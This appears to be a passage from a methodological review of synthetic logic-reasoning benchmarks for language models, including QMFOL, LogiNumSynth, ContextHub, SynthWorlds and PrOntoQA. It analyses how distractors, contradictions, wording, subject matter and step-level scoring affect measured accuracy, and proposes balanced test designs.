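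| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 68.1% | 60.9% | 54.7% |

A model's accuracy without distractors did not predict how much its accuracy would fall when they were added. Qwen3.5-27B was almost 5 points ahead of DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning before distractors were added, but finished 2 points behind. The accuracy of the two best models barely fell, though GPT-5.4's errors rose from 11 to 21.

Some answers changed from wrong to right when the problems included distractors. Zheng and colleagues suggest that distractors can prompt a model to think more deeply. Chance explains the change equally well, because they recorded one answer per problem, and the GPT, Gemini and Claude models they tested give varying answers to the same question.

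Twenty distractor rules added about 600 tokens. To test the effect of length alone, Zheng and colleagues added 600 tokens of placeholder text to the problems without distractors and gave them to Qwen3-32B, the model that distractors had hurt most. It scored 75.7% with the padding, 76.7% without it and 50.4% with the distractors. The rules themselves, rather than the added length, therefore caused the drop, at least for this model and this amount of text. The padding was labelled as unimportant, which made it easy to ignore, so irrelevant text that resembles the rest of the problem could lower the score more.

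### Depth and a crowded environment

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, treat the clutter around a chain of reasoning as its own axis of difficulty. Their generator writes stories in which objects change hands. Alice might own a red ball and give it to Bob, who lends it to Carol, so that Carol has the ball but Bob owns it. Depth, from 1 to 10, is the number of events that affect the object in the question. Environment complexity has six levels, of which the lowest and highest are:

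| | Level 1 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Objects with their own chain of events | 1 | 5 |
| People | 5 to 8 | 18 to 25 |
| Probability that the same people appear in several chains | 0 | 1 |
| Probability of swaps between chains | 0 | 1 |

Depth and complexity are separate settings, but complexity combines the sources of difficulty that this section separated earlier. A higher complexity level adds people, text and irrelevant events, and makes the irrelevant events look more like the relevant ones. A drop in accuracy between these levels doesn't reveal which change caused it.

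In their main experiment, Zhu and colleagues first trained a very small model (107 million parameters) on stories of depth 1 to 4 at the two lowest complexity levels. They then continued with reinforcement learning on 220,000 tasks, varying only how the tasks were spread over depth and complexity. On questions that follow events forwards, the model was right 56% of the time after training on a mixture of depths and complexity levels, but only 45% of the time after training that extended depth alone or complexity alone. Learning to follow a long chain therefore did not fully teach the model to find the chain among other information, or the reverse. Zhu and colleagues ran each version once, so small differences between versions mean little, but this difference is 11 points.

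Zhu and colleagues also tested existing models, giving each one three solved examples. GPT-5.4 solved 83% of the forward questions but only 27% of the backward questions, which asked for a missing event or starting fact. Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1, two other 2026 models, showed almost the same gap. Zhu and colleagues argue that irrelevant events make backward questions especially hard, since each one adds possible states that the missing event might explain. However, they counted an answer as correct only if every step also matched the stored derivation, so part of the gap may come from right answers whose working did not match.

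### Contradictions

Islam and colleagues followed their series on chain length and distractors with a third in which the premises conflict. A shortened version of such a problem looks like this:

> If kep, then mul. If mul, then tas. If tas, then vor.
>
> Kep holds.
>
> Tas is false.
>
> *Is vor true?*

The rules imply that tas is true, but one premise is that tas is false. The real problems have a chain of five rules and 1 to 128 distractor rules, with the contradicting premise before or after them. The model must answer True, False or Indeterminate, and Islam and colleagues count only Indeterminate as correct.

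Nine of the sixteen models are reasoning models. The other seven are instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests and usually answer without long working. The table sets six of the sixteen beside an imaginary model that always says "True":

| Model | Chain of 128 rules | Chain of 4 rules with 128 distractors | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Always answers "True"* | *100%* | *100%* | *0%* |
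| Gemma 3 27B, instruction-tuned | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B, instruction-tuned | 100% | 100% | 0.3% |
| Phi-4-mini, instruction-tuned | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, reasoning | 100% | 100% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, reasoning | 85% | 65% (at 64 distractors) | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, reasoning | 70% | 80% | 72.5% |

All seven instruction-tuned models scored 100% on the longest chains, but together they recognised only one contradiction. Islam and colleagues interpret this as evidence that such models can follow long chains but tend to overlook conflicting premises.

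The scores don't support that conclusion because, as mentioned earlier, the correct answer is always "True" in the first two series and "Indeterminate" in the third. The imaginary model's answers don't depend on the problem text, yet it matches Gemma 3 27B exactly and beats Phi-4-mini. Phi-4-mini's lower score with many distractors does show that its answers depend on the text to some extent, but the first two series could not have revealed a strong preference for "True".

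Another reason for doubt is that the instruction-tuned models could write at most 128 tokens, too few to work through 128 rules one by one. They may have followed the chain internally, or they may have learned that such questions usually have the answer "True". ScaleLogic provides better evidence that small models can handle long plain chains. In that benchmark, always giving the same answer would score only 25%, and a small model learned to solve most chains of up to 96 steps.

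The evidence on reasoning models is stronger. gpt-oss-20b answered "Indeterminate" to 72.5% of the contradictory problems, and "True" to all the consistent ones it completed with the longest chain and the most distractors. Always giving the same answer would not produce this pattern, so the added premise must have changed its response. The reasoning models varied widely, though, and a version of Gemma 4 12B scored only 7.5%.

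Whether such a model noticed the contradiction is less clear, because the prompt never says what to answer when premises conflict. It calls the model "a flawless logical reasoning engine", tells it to use only the rules provided, and lists the three permitted answers. At least three readings are reasonable:

- In classical logic, contradictory premises imply every statement, so "True" is as defensible as "False".
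- A solver might treat "tas is false" as a correction that overrides the rule leading to tas. Nothing then establishes vor, and the answer is "Indeterminate", even though the solver has not recognised a conflict.
- A solver might decide that the question has no answer and choose "Indeterminate" for the reason that Islam and colleagues intended.

Both the right and the wrong answers are therefore ambiguous. Four of the five small reasoning models with comparable results did better when the conflicting premise came last, as one would expect if some of them read it as a correction. The fifth small model and all three larger ones did better when it came first, but for two of these four the gap was a single problem. Each score is based on only 20 problems.

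Although the number of distractors ranged from 1 to 128, 14 of the 16 models were tested on contradictions only with a single distractor, because Islam and colleagues stopped testing a model in a series once it fell below 95%. They also excluded answers that the token limit cut off, whereas Kaiser and colleagues counted them as wrong. This left 7 contradictory problems out of 40 for Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

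### A balanced design

Islam and colleagues acknowledge that their test needs balanced answers and varied prompts. One way to balance it is to build several versions of every problem from the same chain, so that a small change to the text changes the correct answer:

| Change to the problem above | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Remove "tas is false" | True |
| Remove "tas is false" and change the last rule to "If tas, then not vor" | False |
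| Remove "tas is false" and the rule "If mul, then tas" | Indeterminate |
| Leave it as it is | Contradictory |

The prompt would define all four answers and state that "Contradictory" applies whenever the premises conflict. A model that always gave the same answer would score 25% at every length and with any number of distractors.

A model could still get the contradictory problems right without reasoning, by answering "Contradictory" whenever a problem contains a negative premise. To prevent this, half the problems of each type should include a negative premise that causes no contradiction, such as "pim is false" where no rule leads to pim. Each version should also appear at every chain length and every number of distractors, so that neither factor can explain a difference in accuracy between contradictory and consistent problems. With four types of problem, three lengths, three numbers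 of distractors and 20 problems per combination, this makes 720 problems per model, compared with 640 in a full run of the original test.

The most informative result would be how often a model outputs "Contradictory" when the premises conflict, minus how often it does so when they don't. A model that always or never outputs it scores zero.

On QMFOL, GPT-5.4 without reasoning answered "Unknown" to most problems whose correct answer was "False", as described earlier, and to 23% of those whose correct answer was "True". In a test like that of Islam and colleagues, the same preference for "Unknown" would lower the model's score on chains and raise its score on contradictions, the opposite of the pattern they found in instruction-tuned models.

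## Wording and subject matter

A generator's stored answer is correct for the English problem only if the sentences match the formulas. Clumsy wording can make a problem harder than its settings suggest, even when the sentences are accurate. Models can also do better on one subject than on another when the logic is identical.

### Templates and rewriting

The safest way to produce the English is with fixed templates, sentences with gaps such as "[name]'s [attribute] is [number]". Once a person has checked that a template means the same as its formula, the program can reuse it thousands of times. RuleTaker worked this way. However, the text is repetitive, and a network trained on it can come to depend on the phrasing, as RuleTaker's was found to do when people reworded the rules. People can also write the problems themselves, as they did for the FOLIO benchmark, but Zheng and colleagues point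 out that this is hard to scale and introduces human errors.

LogiNumSynth gets more variety by combining templates. Liu and colleagues wrote 222 for attribute facts, 20 for relationship facts, 26 for if-then statements, and others for each kind of expression. A rule needs several at once. For "if X visits Y, Y's quick is 3 times X's cold minus 5", the program picks one template each for the if-then form, the visit, the statement about Y's quick, the calculation and the reference to X's cold. That allows up to 26 × 20 × 222 × 15 × 16, or about 27.7 million, wordings of one rule. Many of them are barely English. Five of the published templates combine into this:

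If the "visit" relation holds between X and Y, then Y's "quick" property equals 3 times X's "cold" property, minus 5.

To fix this, Liu and colleagues pass each sentence and its formula to Qwen3-8B, a small language model, and ask for fluent, varied English that keeps the attribute names, the relationships and their order. The formula lets the model correct misleading templates. In one example, the formula multiplies an attribute called "weakened" by 0, so the result is always 0. The template describes this as "decreasing" the attribute "by 0 times", which sounds like leaving it unchanged. The model correctly rewrites this as "0 times the weakened property". It also corrects the "subtraction of 8" mentioned earlier to "plus 8".

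Other rewrites remain hard to parse. The formula is(Lynn, under, 10) gives Lynn a value of 10 for an attribute called "under". The rewrite leaves the template sentence, "The under property for Lynn is represented by the value 10", unchanged. A reader expects "under" to be a preposition and has to work out that it is a name. A more fluent rewrite can be less clear. "The low of Susana is recorded as -8" becomes "Susana's low attribute is recorded as -8", which could mean that one of her attributes is low. Both examples come from the prompt that shows Qwen3-8B what a good rewrite looks like, so the typical rewrite may be no better.

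Many templates also obscure the direction of a relationship. A "correlation" between Jorie and Woodrow would normally also hold between Woodrow and Jorie, but LogiNumSynth's relationships run only one way. The tested models are told in the prompt that direction matters, but they have to infer which way a relationship runs from the order of the names. Liu and colleagues list reversed relationships among the common causes of wrong intermediate steps. Some of these may be reading errors caused by the wording.

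Liu and colleagues describe no check that the rewritten sentences still match their formulas. Strong models' scores are an indirect check, because a model that follows an altered sentence will usually get a number that differs from the stored answer. With three solved examples in the prompt, GPT5-mini solved all 500 problems in the easiest dataset, EL-EN, and 499 of 500 in HL-EN. Unless it inferred the intended meaning of faulty sentences, the rewriting almost never changed a problem's correct answer in these two datasets.

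The same reasoning gives much weaker assurance for the datasets with hard numbers, where GPT5-mini missed 5% to 7% of the problems. These datasets also use templates that the easy ones don't, 15 for subtracting a number and 24 for maximums, minimums, sums and differences, so those templates have had no comparable test.

### Translating back into logic

In QMFOL, a language model writes the whole text and a theorem prover checks the result. Zheng and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning on, in three steps:

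1. The model receives the formulas and a topic, such as "university". It decides what the variables stand for (students, say), gives every property a meaning, such as "is enrolled in the capstone course", and writes one sentence per formula.
2. In a separate request, the model translates the English back into formulas.
3. Vampire, an automated theorem prover, works out from the new formulas whether the conclusion is True, False or Unknown. If this matches the stored answer, the problem is kept. If not, the model writes the text again, and after too many failures the program discards the problem.

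This allows freer wording than templates do, but its accuracy depends on the translator. In early trials, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B often drifted from the assigned meanings. LogiNumSynth rewrites its sentences with a smaller relative of Qwen3-32B, but that task is much less demanding because the model handles one sentence at a time and never has to invent a meaning.

The check compares only the final answer, so a mistranslated distractor can pass if it leaves the answer unchanged. Two errors can also cancel out, which is more likely when the same model translates in both directions. Zheng and colleagues inspected 50 problems by hand and found no inconsistencies, but a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of up to about 6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's almost perfect score on the full benchmark is stronger evidence that few of the stored answers are wrong.

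Discarding failures may also make the benchmark slightly easier, since the problems most likely to fail are those whose wording confused DeepSeek-V3.2.

### One logic, four subjects

QMFOL's problems divide equally among four topics, with the same logical structures in each. The eight models that Zheng and colleagues tested scored as follows:

| Accuracy by topic | Food | Animals | University | Mathematics |
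|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.8% | 98.8% | 99.9% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 97.5% | 96.8% | 98.2% | 97.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on | 93.5% | 95.4% | 96.7% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.6% | 92.2% | 92.9% | 93.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | 78.6% | 77.8% | 84.7% | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning off | 78.8% | 78.9% | 79.7% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.9% | 64.4% | 65.4% | 60.1% |
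| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 57.5% | 59.9% | 61.3% | 62.6% |

The topic made little difference to the two best models, but DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning scored almost 19 points lower on mathematics problems than on university ones. It got about 159 of the 720 mathematics problems wrong. For about 121 of those, it solved a problem with the same logic in all three other topics, so the logic can't explain those errors.

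Zheng and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2 used mathematical knowledge that the premises did not contain. In one problem, a premise is that every natural number is a multiple of 2, and the conclusion is that no natural number is a Mersenne number (one less than a power of 2, such as 7 or 31). The stored answer is Unknown, because the premises don't settle the question. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered True, reasoning that Mersenne numbers are odd and that, according to the premise, no natural number is odd.

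Zheng and colleagues count this as a mistake because a solver should use only the premises. But the problem also breaks their own instructions to the translator, which required all the properties to be independent in meaning, because a number can't be both a Mersenne number and a multiple of 2. Translating back can't catch this kind of fault because it replaces each property with a symbol, which removes the connection between their meanings. The strongest models usually gave the stored answer anyway, so they were apparently better at setting aside what they knew.

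### Believable, unbelievable and meaningless content

Psychologists have long known that people also reason less reliably when the content of a problem doesn't support the right conclusion. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, compared people with language models on this. A figure caption on EurekAlert!, a science news service, describes the design. Each of three datasets presents the same logical structures with content that agrees with what people believe, contradicts it, or means nothing. These three arguments, for example, are equally valid:

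| Content | Argument |
|---|---|
| Believable | All oaks are trees. All trees are plants. So all oaks are plants. |
| Unbelievable | All oaks are fish. All fish are metals. So all oaks are metals. |
| Meaningless | All dals are vems. All vems are torps. So all dals are torps. |

Both people and models were generally more accurate on believable content than on the other two kinds. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect may not hold for current ones. The result still matters for benchmark design because it shows that meaningless content is not neutral, even for people.

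Hua, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Logic*, found a different pattern in stronger models. Their benchmark, ContextHub, starts from logical templates at four levels of difficulty. It presents each one with bare variables and again as a passage about a real subject, such as religion or technology. The passages were written by language models, and the team checked them with Claude 3 Opus and five human annotators. The next table gives results on deductive problems. The scores are average F1, which combines the accuracy on True, False and undetermined problems, and guessing would earn about 33:

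| Model (2024) | Level 1, variables | Level 1, nine subjects | Level 4, variables | Level 4, nine subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 67–90 | 84 | 40–53 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 100 | 72–86 | 77 | 45–54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78 | 76–90 | 45 | 44–55 |

The two large models did much better with bare variables than with any real subject, while the small model usually did slightly better with a subject. Faulty passages can't explain gaps this large, because in a final sample of 220 questions, the annotators judged that all the passages at the first three levels and 96% of those at level 4 followed their templates.

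At least two things could explain why context hurt the large models. One is that the passages involve topics a model already has beliefs about, such as who developed a mathematical theory. Another is that a passage hides the logical structure. With variables, "A or B implies C" is almost a formula already, but with a passage, a solver has to extract the structure before reasoning about it. ContextHub changes both at once, so its results don't show how much each contributes.

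Believable content helps when a solver's beliefs already point to the right answer. Hua and colleagues screened out questions that general knowledge could answer, so their subject matter could mislead a model but rarely help it. This probably explains why their results disagree with those of Lampinen and colleagues. Help from prior beliefs would also explain why InstructGPT did best on the truthful version of Saparov and He's problems.

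Hua and colleagues also trained models on each kind of problem, using 1,280 examples. Models trained on bare variables improved on similar problems but did much worse on passages, while models trained on passages did well on both.

### SynthWorlds

ContextHub compares a passage with a set of symbols. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) makes a closer comparison, using two versions of the same text collection that differ only in names and dates. Each version has 6,290 linked pages, like a small Wikipedia, and contains about 161,000 facts.

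The facts come from Wikidata, a public database that stores statements such as "Ryan Reynolds, born in, Vancouver". Gu and colleagues sampled a connected set of these facts and used a language model to rename every person, place and organisation. A river's new name still sounds like the name of a river, and names that derive from one another still match. For example, Vancouver becomes Metronis, so George Vancouver, after whom the city is named, becomes Altheon Metronis. They also moved all dates 39 years later, which preserves their order and the gaps between them. They left out populations and heights, since a mountain 8,848 metres high is recognisable under any name.

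A language model then wrote each page using the invented names, so it couldn't add facts it remembered about the real ones. A second step tagged every name with an identifier, and a third replaced the invented names with the real ones. The writer Robert Silverberg, born in Brooklyn in 1935, appears in the collection with invented names as Yardley Raleth Quor, born in Myrthwood in 1974.

Gu and colleagues also told a model that each page described a real entity under a false name, asked it to guess the entity, and deleted every page whose entity it identified. Two researchers checked 798 facts against the pages and found no contradictions.

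The first task was a set of 1,200 questions that each require facts from several pages, such as who gave their name to the city where Ryan Reynolds was born. The same question in the invented world asks about Derek Veylan. Two models answered under four conditions: from memory alone, after one search of the collection, while alternating between searching and reasoning, and with ten pages that included all the necessary ones. The table shows F1 scores, which here measure how closely the words of an answer match the correct answer:

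| | GPT-5-mini, real names | GPT-5-mini, invented names | Gap | Gemini 2.0 Flash, real names | Gemini 2.0 Flash, invented names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 19.4 | 0.6 | 18.8 |
| One search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 37.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 |
| Searching and reasoning in turn | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 | 46.8 | 38.3 | 8.5 |
| Necessary pages supplied | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 | 75.4 | 80.3 | −4.9 |

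Both models scored close to zero on the invented names when answering from memory alone, which confirms that the names kept them from using memorized facts. The gap of about 20 points comes from questions they could answer from memory of the real world.

Searching raised all the scores, but a single search slightly widened the gap. The search tool, which itself uses a language model to index the pages, probably caused much of this. On GPT-5-mini's questions, one search found 56% of the necessary pages in the real collection and 45% in the invented one.

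When the models received the necessary pages, the gap reversed. The reversal is larger than the margin of error for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but small enough to be chance for GPT-5-mini. Gu and colleagues suggest that with real names, remembered facts distract a model from the provided text.

In the second task, a model had to get from one page to another by clicking links, in at most 30 steps. When it could see only the links, GPT-5-mini succeeded 50.8% of the time with real names and 19.8% with invented ones. Giving it the text of each page barely changed its success rate with real names (52.3%) but raised it to 30.6% with invented ones. With real names, a model could use geography and history that it had not read on any page. One model chose a link to Ghent on the way to Brussels because it knew that Ghent is in Belgium. In 48% of steps in the links-only condition, GPT-5-mini's written reasoning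 mentioned something the model had not yet come across.

Both models are from 2025. A newer model might have a smaller gap because it searches better, or a larger one because it has memorized more.

### Does invented content isolate reasoning?

Liu and colleagues argue that because the words in a LogiNumSynth problem are combined at random, nothing a model learned in training is likely to help, and the score should reflect reasoning alone. The SynthWorlds results from memory and from following links support the claim about training, because they show how much a model can gain from real names without reasoning from the text. DeepSeek-V3.2's mathematics errors also support the argument, since real content can lead a model away from a valid conclusion.

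The counterargument is that strange content adds its own difficulty. Gu and colleagues point out that a model may fail on an invented problem because the reasoning is too hard or because it lacks background knowledge it normally relies on. Supporting evidence includes Lampinen and colleagues' results on meaningless content, InstructGPT's lower scores on invented categories, and the small Llama model's slightly better performance on real subjects. These results all come from older or smaller models. GPT-4o did best on bare variables, and GPT-5-mini did no worse with invented names when it was given the right pages, which is the SynthWorlds condition closest to a LogiNumSynth problem.

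That evidence doesn't fully answer the objection to LogiNumSynth. SynthWorlds puts its invented names in ordinary sentences about births, cities and prizes, but LogiNumSynth uses real words in roles they never have, so that someone's "iranian" can be 2 and someone's "under" can be 10. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these relationships have no real-world meaning, and say the only current remedy is to have experts write the content.

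A cheaper experiment would measure how much the vocabulary matters. The program already stores the formulas, so it could write each problem three times and change only the words:

| Vocabulary | The same rule |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | If X funds Y, Y's bank balance is 3 times X's profit minus 5. |
| LogiNumSynth's | If X visits Y, Y's quick is 3 times X's cold minus 5. |
| Made-up | If X zorbs Y, Y's plim is 3 times X's dask minus 5. |

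The ordinary version would need quantities that can be negative, such as profits, to suit the hard datasets. If a model scored the same on all three versions, the odd vocabulary would not be lowering its score. If it did worse only on the middle version, LogiNumSynth would partly be measuring how well the model reads sentences like the one about Lynn.

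## Scoring the answer and scoring the steps

Most of the scores above count only final answers. Liu and colleagues also scored each model's reasoning steps against the gold steps, and for many models the two scores differ widely.

### How process accuracy works

The prompt tells the model to reason freely first and then summarise its steps in a set format. Each line of the summary must cite a rule and every fact or earlier conclusion that the step uses, including those that only supply a number. In the problem about Dave and Mira, the first three facts are that Dave visits Mira, that Dave's cold is 4 and that Mira's loud is 7. A perfect summary would be:

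> Rule 1 & fact 1 & fact 2 ⇒ conclusion 1: Mira's quick is 7.
>
> Rule 2 & fact 1 & fact 2 ⇒ conclusion 2: Mira follows Dave.
>
> Rule 3 & conclusion 1 & conclusion 2 & fact 3 ⇒ conclusion 3: Dave's loud is 15.

A model may not follow the required format, so two tools extract the steps in parallel. A parser searches the text, and Qwen3-8B rewrites the model's output in the required format. The program cross-checks the two results, then tests whether each step's cited facts satisfy the rule's conditions and whether its conclusion is correct.

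The score for a problem runs from 0 to 1:

- A fully correct derivation that ends in the right answer scores 1, even if its route differs from the gold steps.
- A wrong answer scores the share of the gold conclusions that the model derived correctly. In the problem about Suki, the model got five of the six steps right and slipped on the last, so it scored 5/6.

These rules don't cover a right answer with a flawed derivation, but the published examples show that it also earns a share.

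The rules give full credit for a correct alternative route but can give little partial credit if that route contains a mistake. DeepSeek-R1 solved the problem about Charlton in two steps instead of five and scored 1. If it had made a mistake on its second step, it would have scored 1/5, because only one of the five gold conclusions appears on its route. A model that followed the gold route and made a mistake on the last step would have scored 4/5.

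In the published examples, a step that uses a wrong earlier conclusion also earns no credit, even if its own logic is sound. Because it is hard to say whether such a step is itself wrong, *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark for models that grade reasoning, tests only whether they can identify the first wrong step.

### The gap between the two scores

The table shows both scores for six models from 2024 and 2025, with no solved examples in the prompt. Both datasets have easy numbers, and only the logic changes:

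| Model | EL-EN, answers | EL-EN, steps | HL-EN, answers | HL-EN, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT5-mini (August 2025) | 99.6% | 98.4% | 99.4% | 92.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 99.0% | 97.9% | 98.2% | 86.8% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (2025) | 97.6% | 63.9% | 83.4% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-32B (2025) | 91.6% | 76.0% | 81.2% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 92.0% | 77.4% | 59.4% | 9.6% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning (2025) | 65.2% | 4.8% | 40.0% | 2.4% |

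Hard logic lowered process accuracy much more than answer accuracy. On HL-EN, Qwen3-32B still got four in five answers right but earned only 15% of the credit for its steps. Hard numbers lowered process accuracy far less than hard logic did. GPT-4o's process accuracy fell from 77.4% to 60.0% on EL-HN and to 9.6% on HL-EN.

With hard numbers, DeepSeek-R1 answered 92.6% of problems correctly under both easy and hard logic, but its process accuracy fell from 91.9% to 76.4% when the logic was hard. Liu and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek-R1 and GPT5-mini can handle the logic but struggle to present clear, sound reasoning. On exHL-HN, where both models' answers got much worse, process accuracy was 12.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and 23.2% for GPT5-mini.

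### Right answers from wrong steps

Liu and colleagues also read individual solutions and sorted the errors behind right answers into three types. One published case of each type shows how the scoring works:

| Type of error | Gold step | The model's step | Final answer | Process accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong use of a rule | Garey's "liquid" is 52, from a rule and four facts | The same conclusion, citing only three of the facts | 603 (right) | 0.5 |
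| Wrong calculation | Arvie's "canadian" is 25,913 | Arvie's "canadian" is 26,047 | −69 (right) | 0.6 |
| Wrong intermediate result | Joscelin "unsettles" Clementia | Clementia "unsettles" Joscelin | 7 (right) | 0.3 |

In the first case, one missing citation halved the score. The derivation has four steps, and the model apparently lost credit for both the step with the missing fact and the last step, which uses the earlier step's conclusion.

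The second case shows how a right answer can survive a wrong calculation. The correct value for Arvie is (4 × 6,475 − 67) − (−80) = 25,913. The model's 26,047 is what a solver gets by adding 67 instead of subtracting it. The last rule then sets Granville's "withdrawn" to

min(88 × 25,913 − 96, −69) = min(2,280,248, −69) = −69.

With the wrong number, the first part becomes 2,292,040, and the minimum is still −69. Any positive whole number for Arvie would have given the same answer.

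A small change to the problem about Dave and Mira has the same effect. Rule 3 sets Dave's loud to the larger of two numbers, which are 2 times Mira's quick plus 1, and Mira's loud, 7. If the rule took the smaller number instead, the answer would be 7, and most mistakes in working out Mira's quick would disappear:

| How the solver works out Mira's quick | Mira's quick | Answer with "larger" | Answer with "smaller" |
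|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly, as 3 × 4 − 5 | 7 | 15 | 7 |
| Takes 3 × 4 to be 14 | 9 | 19 | 7 |
| Forgets to subtract 5 | 12 | 25 | 7 |
| Adds 5 instead | 17 | 35 | 7 |
| Subtracts the wrong way round, as 5 − 12 | −7 | 7 | −13 |

If the rule uses "smaller", any value of 3 or more for Mira's quick gives the right answer. In the datasets with hard numbers, half the numeric rules combine two expressions, and half of those take a maximum or minimum. About one numeric rule in four can therefore give the right answer from a wrong input.

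The datasets with easy numbers contain no maximums or minimums, but their settings suggest that correct answers can hide errors in another way. Liu and colleagues do not report this effect. Constants, retrievals and calculations are equally likely in these datasets, and the last rule of every derivation must conclude a number, so about a third of the last rules should state a constant. A solver can find that rule, read off the number and answer correctly without proving that the rule's conditions hold.

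In one published EL-EN problem, the solver must find the value of Maryann's "iranian" attribute. In the gold steps, Bengt "finalizes" Maryann, and a rule about finalizing then sets her "iranian" to 2. The rule states the number, so a solver could answer 2 without knowing who finalizes whom. This shortcut fails if the solver picks the wrong rule for the attribute. With 15 rules and 15 attributes, an average of less than one other rule sets the queried attribute. This problem seems to have one, because Phi-4-reasoning-plus cited a different rule for Maryann's "iranian" and answered 4.

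Last rules that reduce to constants can't explain most of the gap between the answer and step scores. Even if Qwen3-32B read off the answer to every such problem in HL-EN, about 48 of its 81 points came from other problems. On HL-HN, only about 1 last rule in 18 should reduce to a constant, yet Qwen3-32B scored 72.2% for answers and 13.5% for steps.

A broader version of the same habit might explain more. A solver could work backwards from the query, assume that every rule it meets applies, and calculate only the numbers it needs. In the problem about Suki, three of the six steps supply numbers for the answer, and the other three only establish conditions. A solver who skipped those three would still reach −15,388,764, but would score only 1/6 because the later two of its three steps cite conditions it never proved. A right answer with that score is close to Qwen3-32B's pattern.

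### Poor reasoning or poor reporting

Liu and colleagues regard process accuracy as a more faithful measure of reasoning than answer accuracy, but it may partly measure how well a model follows the format and cites its sources.

Phi-4-mini-reasoning's scores on EL-EN are the best evidence for this reading. It answered 65.2% of the 500 problems correctly but had a process accuracy of 4.8%, or 24 points in total. The specified depth is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, so about 167 problems take a single step, whose conclusion is the answer. The model can't have earned full credit on more than 24 of these. If it solved them at its average rate, it got about 109 right, and at least 85 of those correct answers earned no credit, either because it cited the wrong rule or facts or because the tools couldn't recover a usable summary.

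Phi-4-mini-instruct, an instruction-tuned model of the same size, got fewer answers right (52.2%) but scored almost four times as high on its steps (18.0%). On EL-HN, adding three solved examples to the prompt raised Qwen3-1.7B's process accuracy from 4.5% to 22.5%, but its answer accuracy rose by only two percentage points. The examples seem to have taught it how to write the summary more than how to solve the problem.

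Examples barely helped when the logic was hard. Qwen3-32B's process accuracy on HL-EN was 15.0% without examples and 15.6% with three. The format may still matter there, because each step has more to cite and errors carry forward. If a model reasoned perfectly but got 10% of its citations wrong, and each step used the one before it, it would earn about 73% of the credit on two steps with two citations each, and about 34% on five steps with four citations each. Qwen3-32B fell from 76% to 15%, so citation errors at this rate could explain much of its drop but not all of it.

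Research on output formats gives the rival reading some support. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that asking for structured output lowered the reasoning scores of every open-weight model tested but had little effect on recent closed models. Letting a model write freely and then reformat its answer recovered most of the loss. LogiNumSynth's prompt already uses this order, so its format probably causes few wrong answers. It can still lower the score for the steps, because that score depends on the summary.

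The size of format effects is disputed. Experiments in *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) suggest that the same formatting request can be harmless to a strong model but severely harm a weaker one near the limit of its ability. The paper also cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

Both readings predict that weak models will score badly on steps, especially when the logic is hard, so the published scores can't separate them. An experimenter could separate them by giving each model a correct solution in ordinary prose and asking only for the summary. Any credit lost would then be due to reporting. It would also help to know how often the extraction agrees with a human reader. Liu and colleagues don't report this, but they acknowledge that some scoring errors are inevitable, particularly when the steps are long or interleaved.

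### Turning the working back into logic

In an earlier method that needed no set summary, Saparov and He made PrOntoQA's sentences simple enough for a program to translate back into logic, using the grammar that had produced them. The solved examples in the prompt used these sentences, so InstructGPT wrote its reasoning in the same style. The program then classified each step by whether it followed from earlier ones, whether it skipped a step, and whether it helped to reach the conclusion.

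Suppose that Fae is a cat, cats are carnivores, carnivores are mammals, and carnivores are not herbivorous. The task is to decide whether Fae is not herbivorous. These steps show the differences:

| Step | How the program classes it |
|---|---|
| Fae is a cat, so Fae is a carnivore. | Valid and useful |
| Fae is a cat, so Fae is not herbivorous. | Valid, but skips a step |
| Every cat is a mammal. | Valid only with an extra rule of logic that joins two general statements |
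| Fae is a carnivore, so Fae is a mammal. | Valid but misleading, since it leads away from the question |
| Every carnivore is a cat. | Invalid |

Saparov and He counted a proof as correct if a path of acceptable steps led from the premises to the conclusion, and they tried four definitions of "acceptable". The strictest allowed only single applications of the kind of rule in the gold proof, while the most lenient also allowed skipped steps and an extra rule of logic. Across 48 experiments, the strictest score had little relation to answer accuracy, and the most lenient score followed it most closely. They concluded that strict scoring may underestimate a model's reasoning. The comparison shows only which proof score best predicts answers, but it suggests that LogiNumSynth's process accuracy may also underestimate reasoning, because it doesn't allow skipped steps and requires complete citations.

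Under this classification, 93.2% of InstructGPT's steps in five-step problems with invented names were strictly valid. Its first departure from the gold proof was usually a valid but misleading step, and the longer it stayed off the right path, the less likely it was to return. For smaller models, the first departure was more often an invalid or skipped step.

### Storing every proof

Each PrOntoQA problem has one proof, and LogiNumSynth stores one derivation even when others exist. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 900 problems, each stored with all of its 2 to 19 proofs. It counts a set of premises as a separate proof if the set establishes the conclusion and would no longer do so if any one premise were removed. Like ScaleLogic, its generator uses fresh symbols to prevent accidental proofs, except where two proofs are meant to share a premise.

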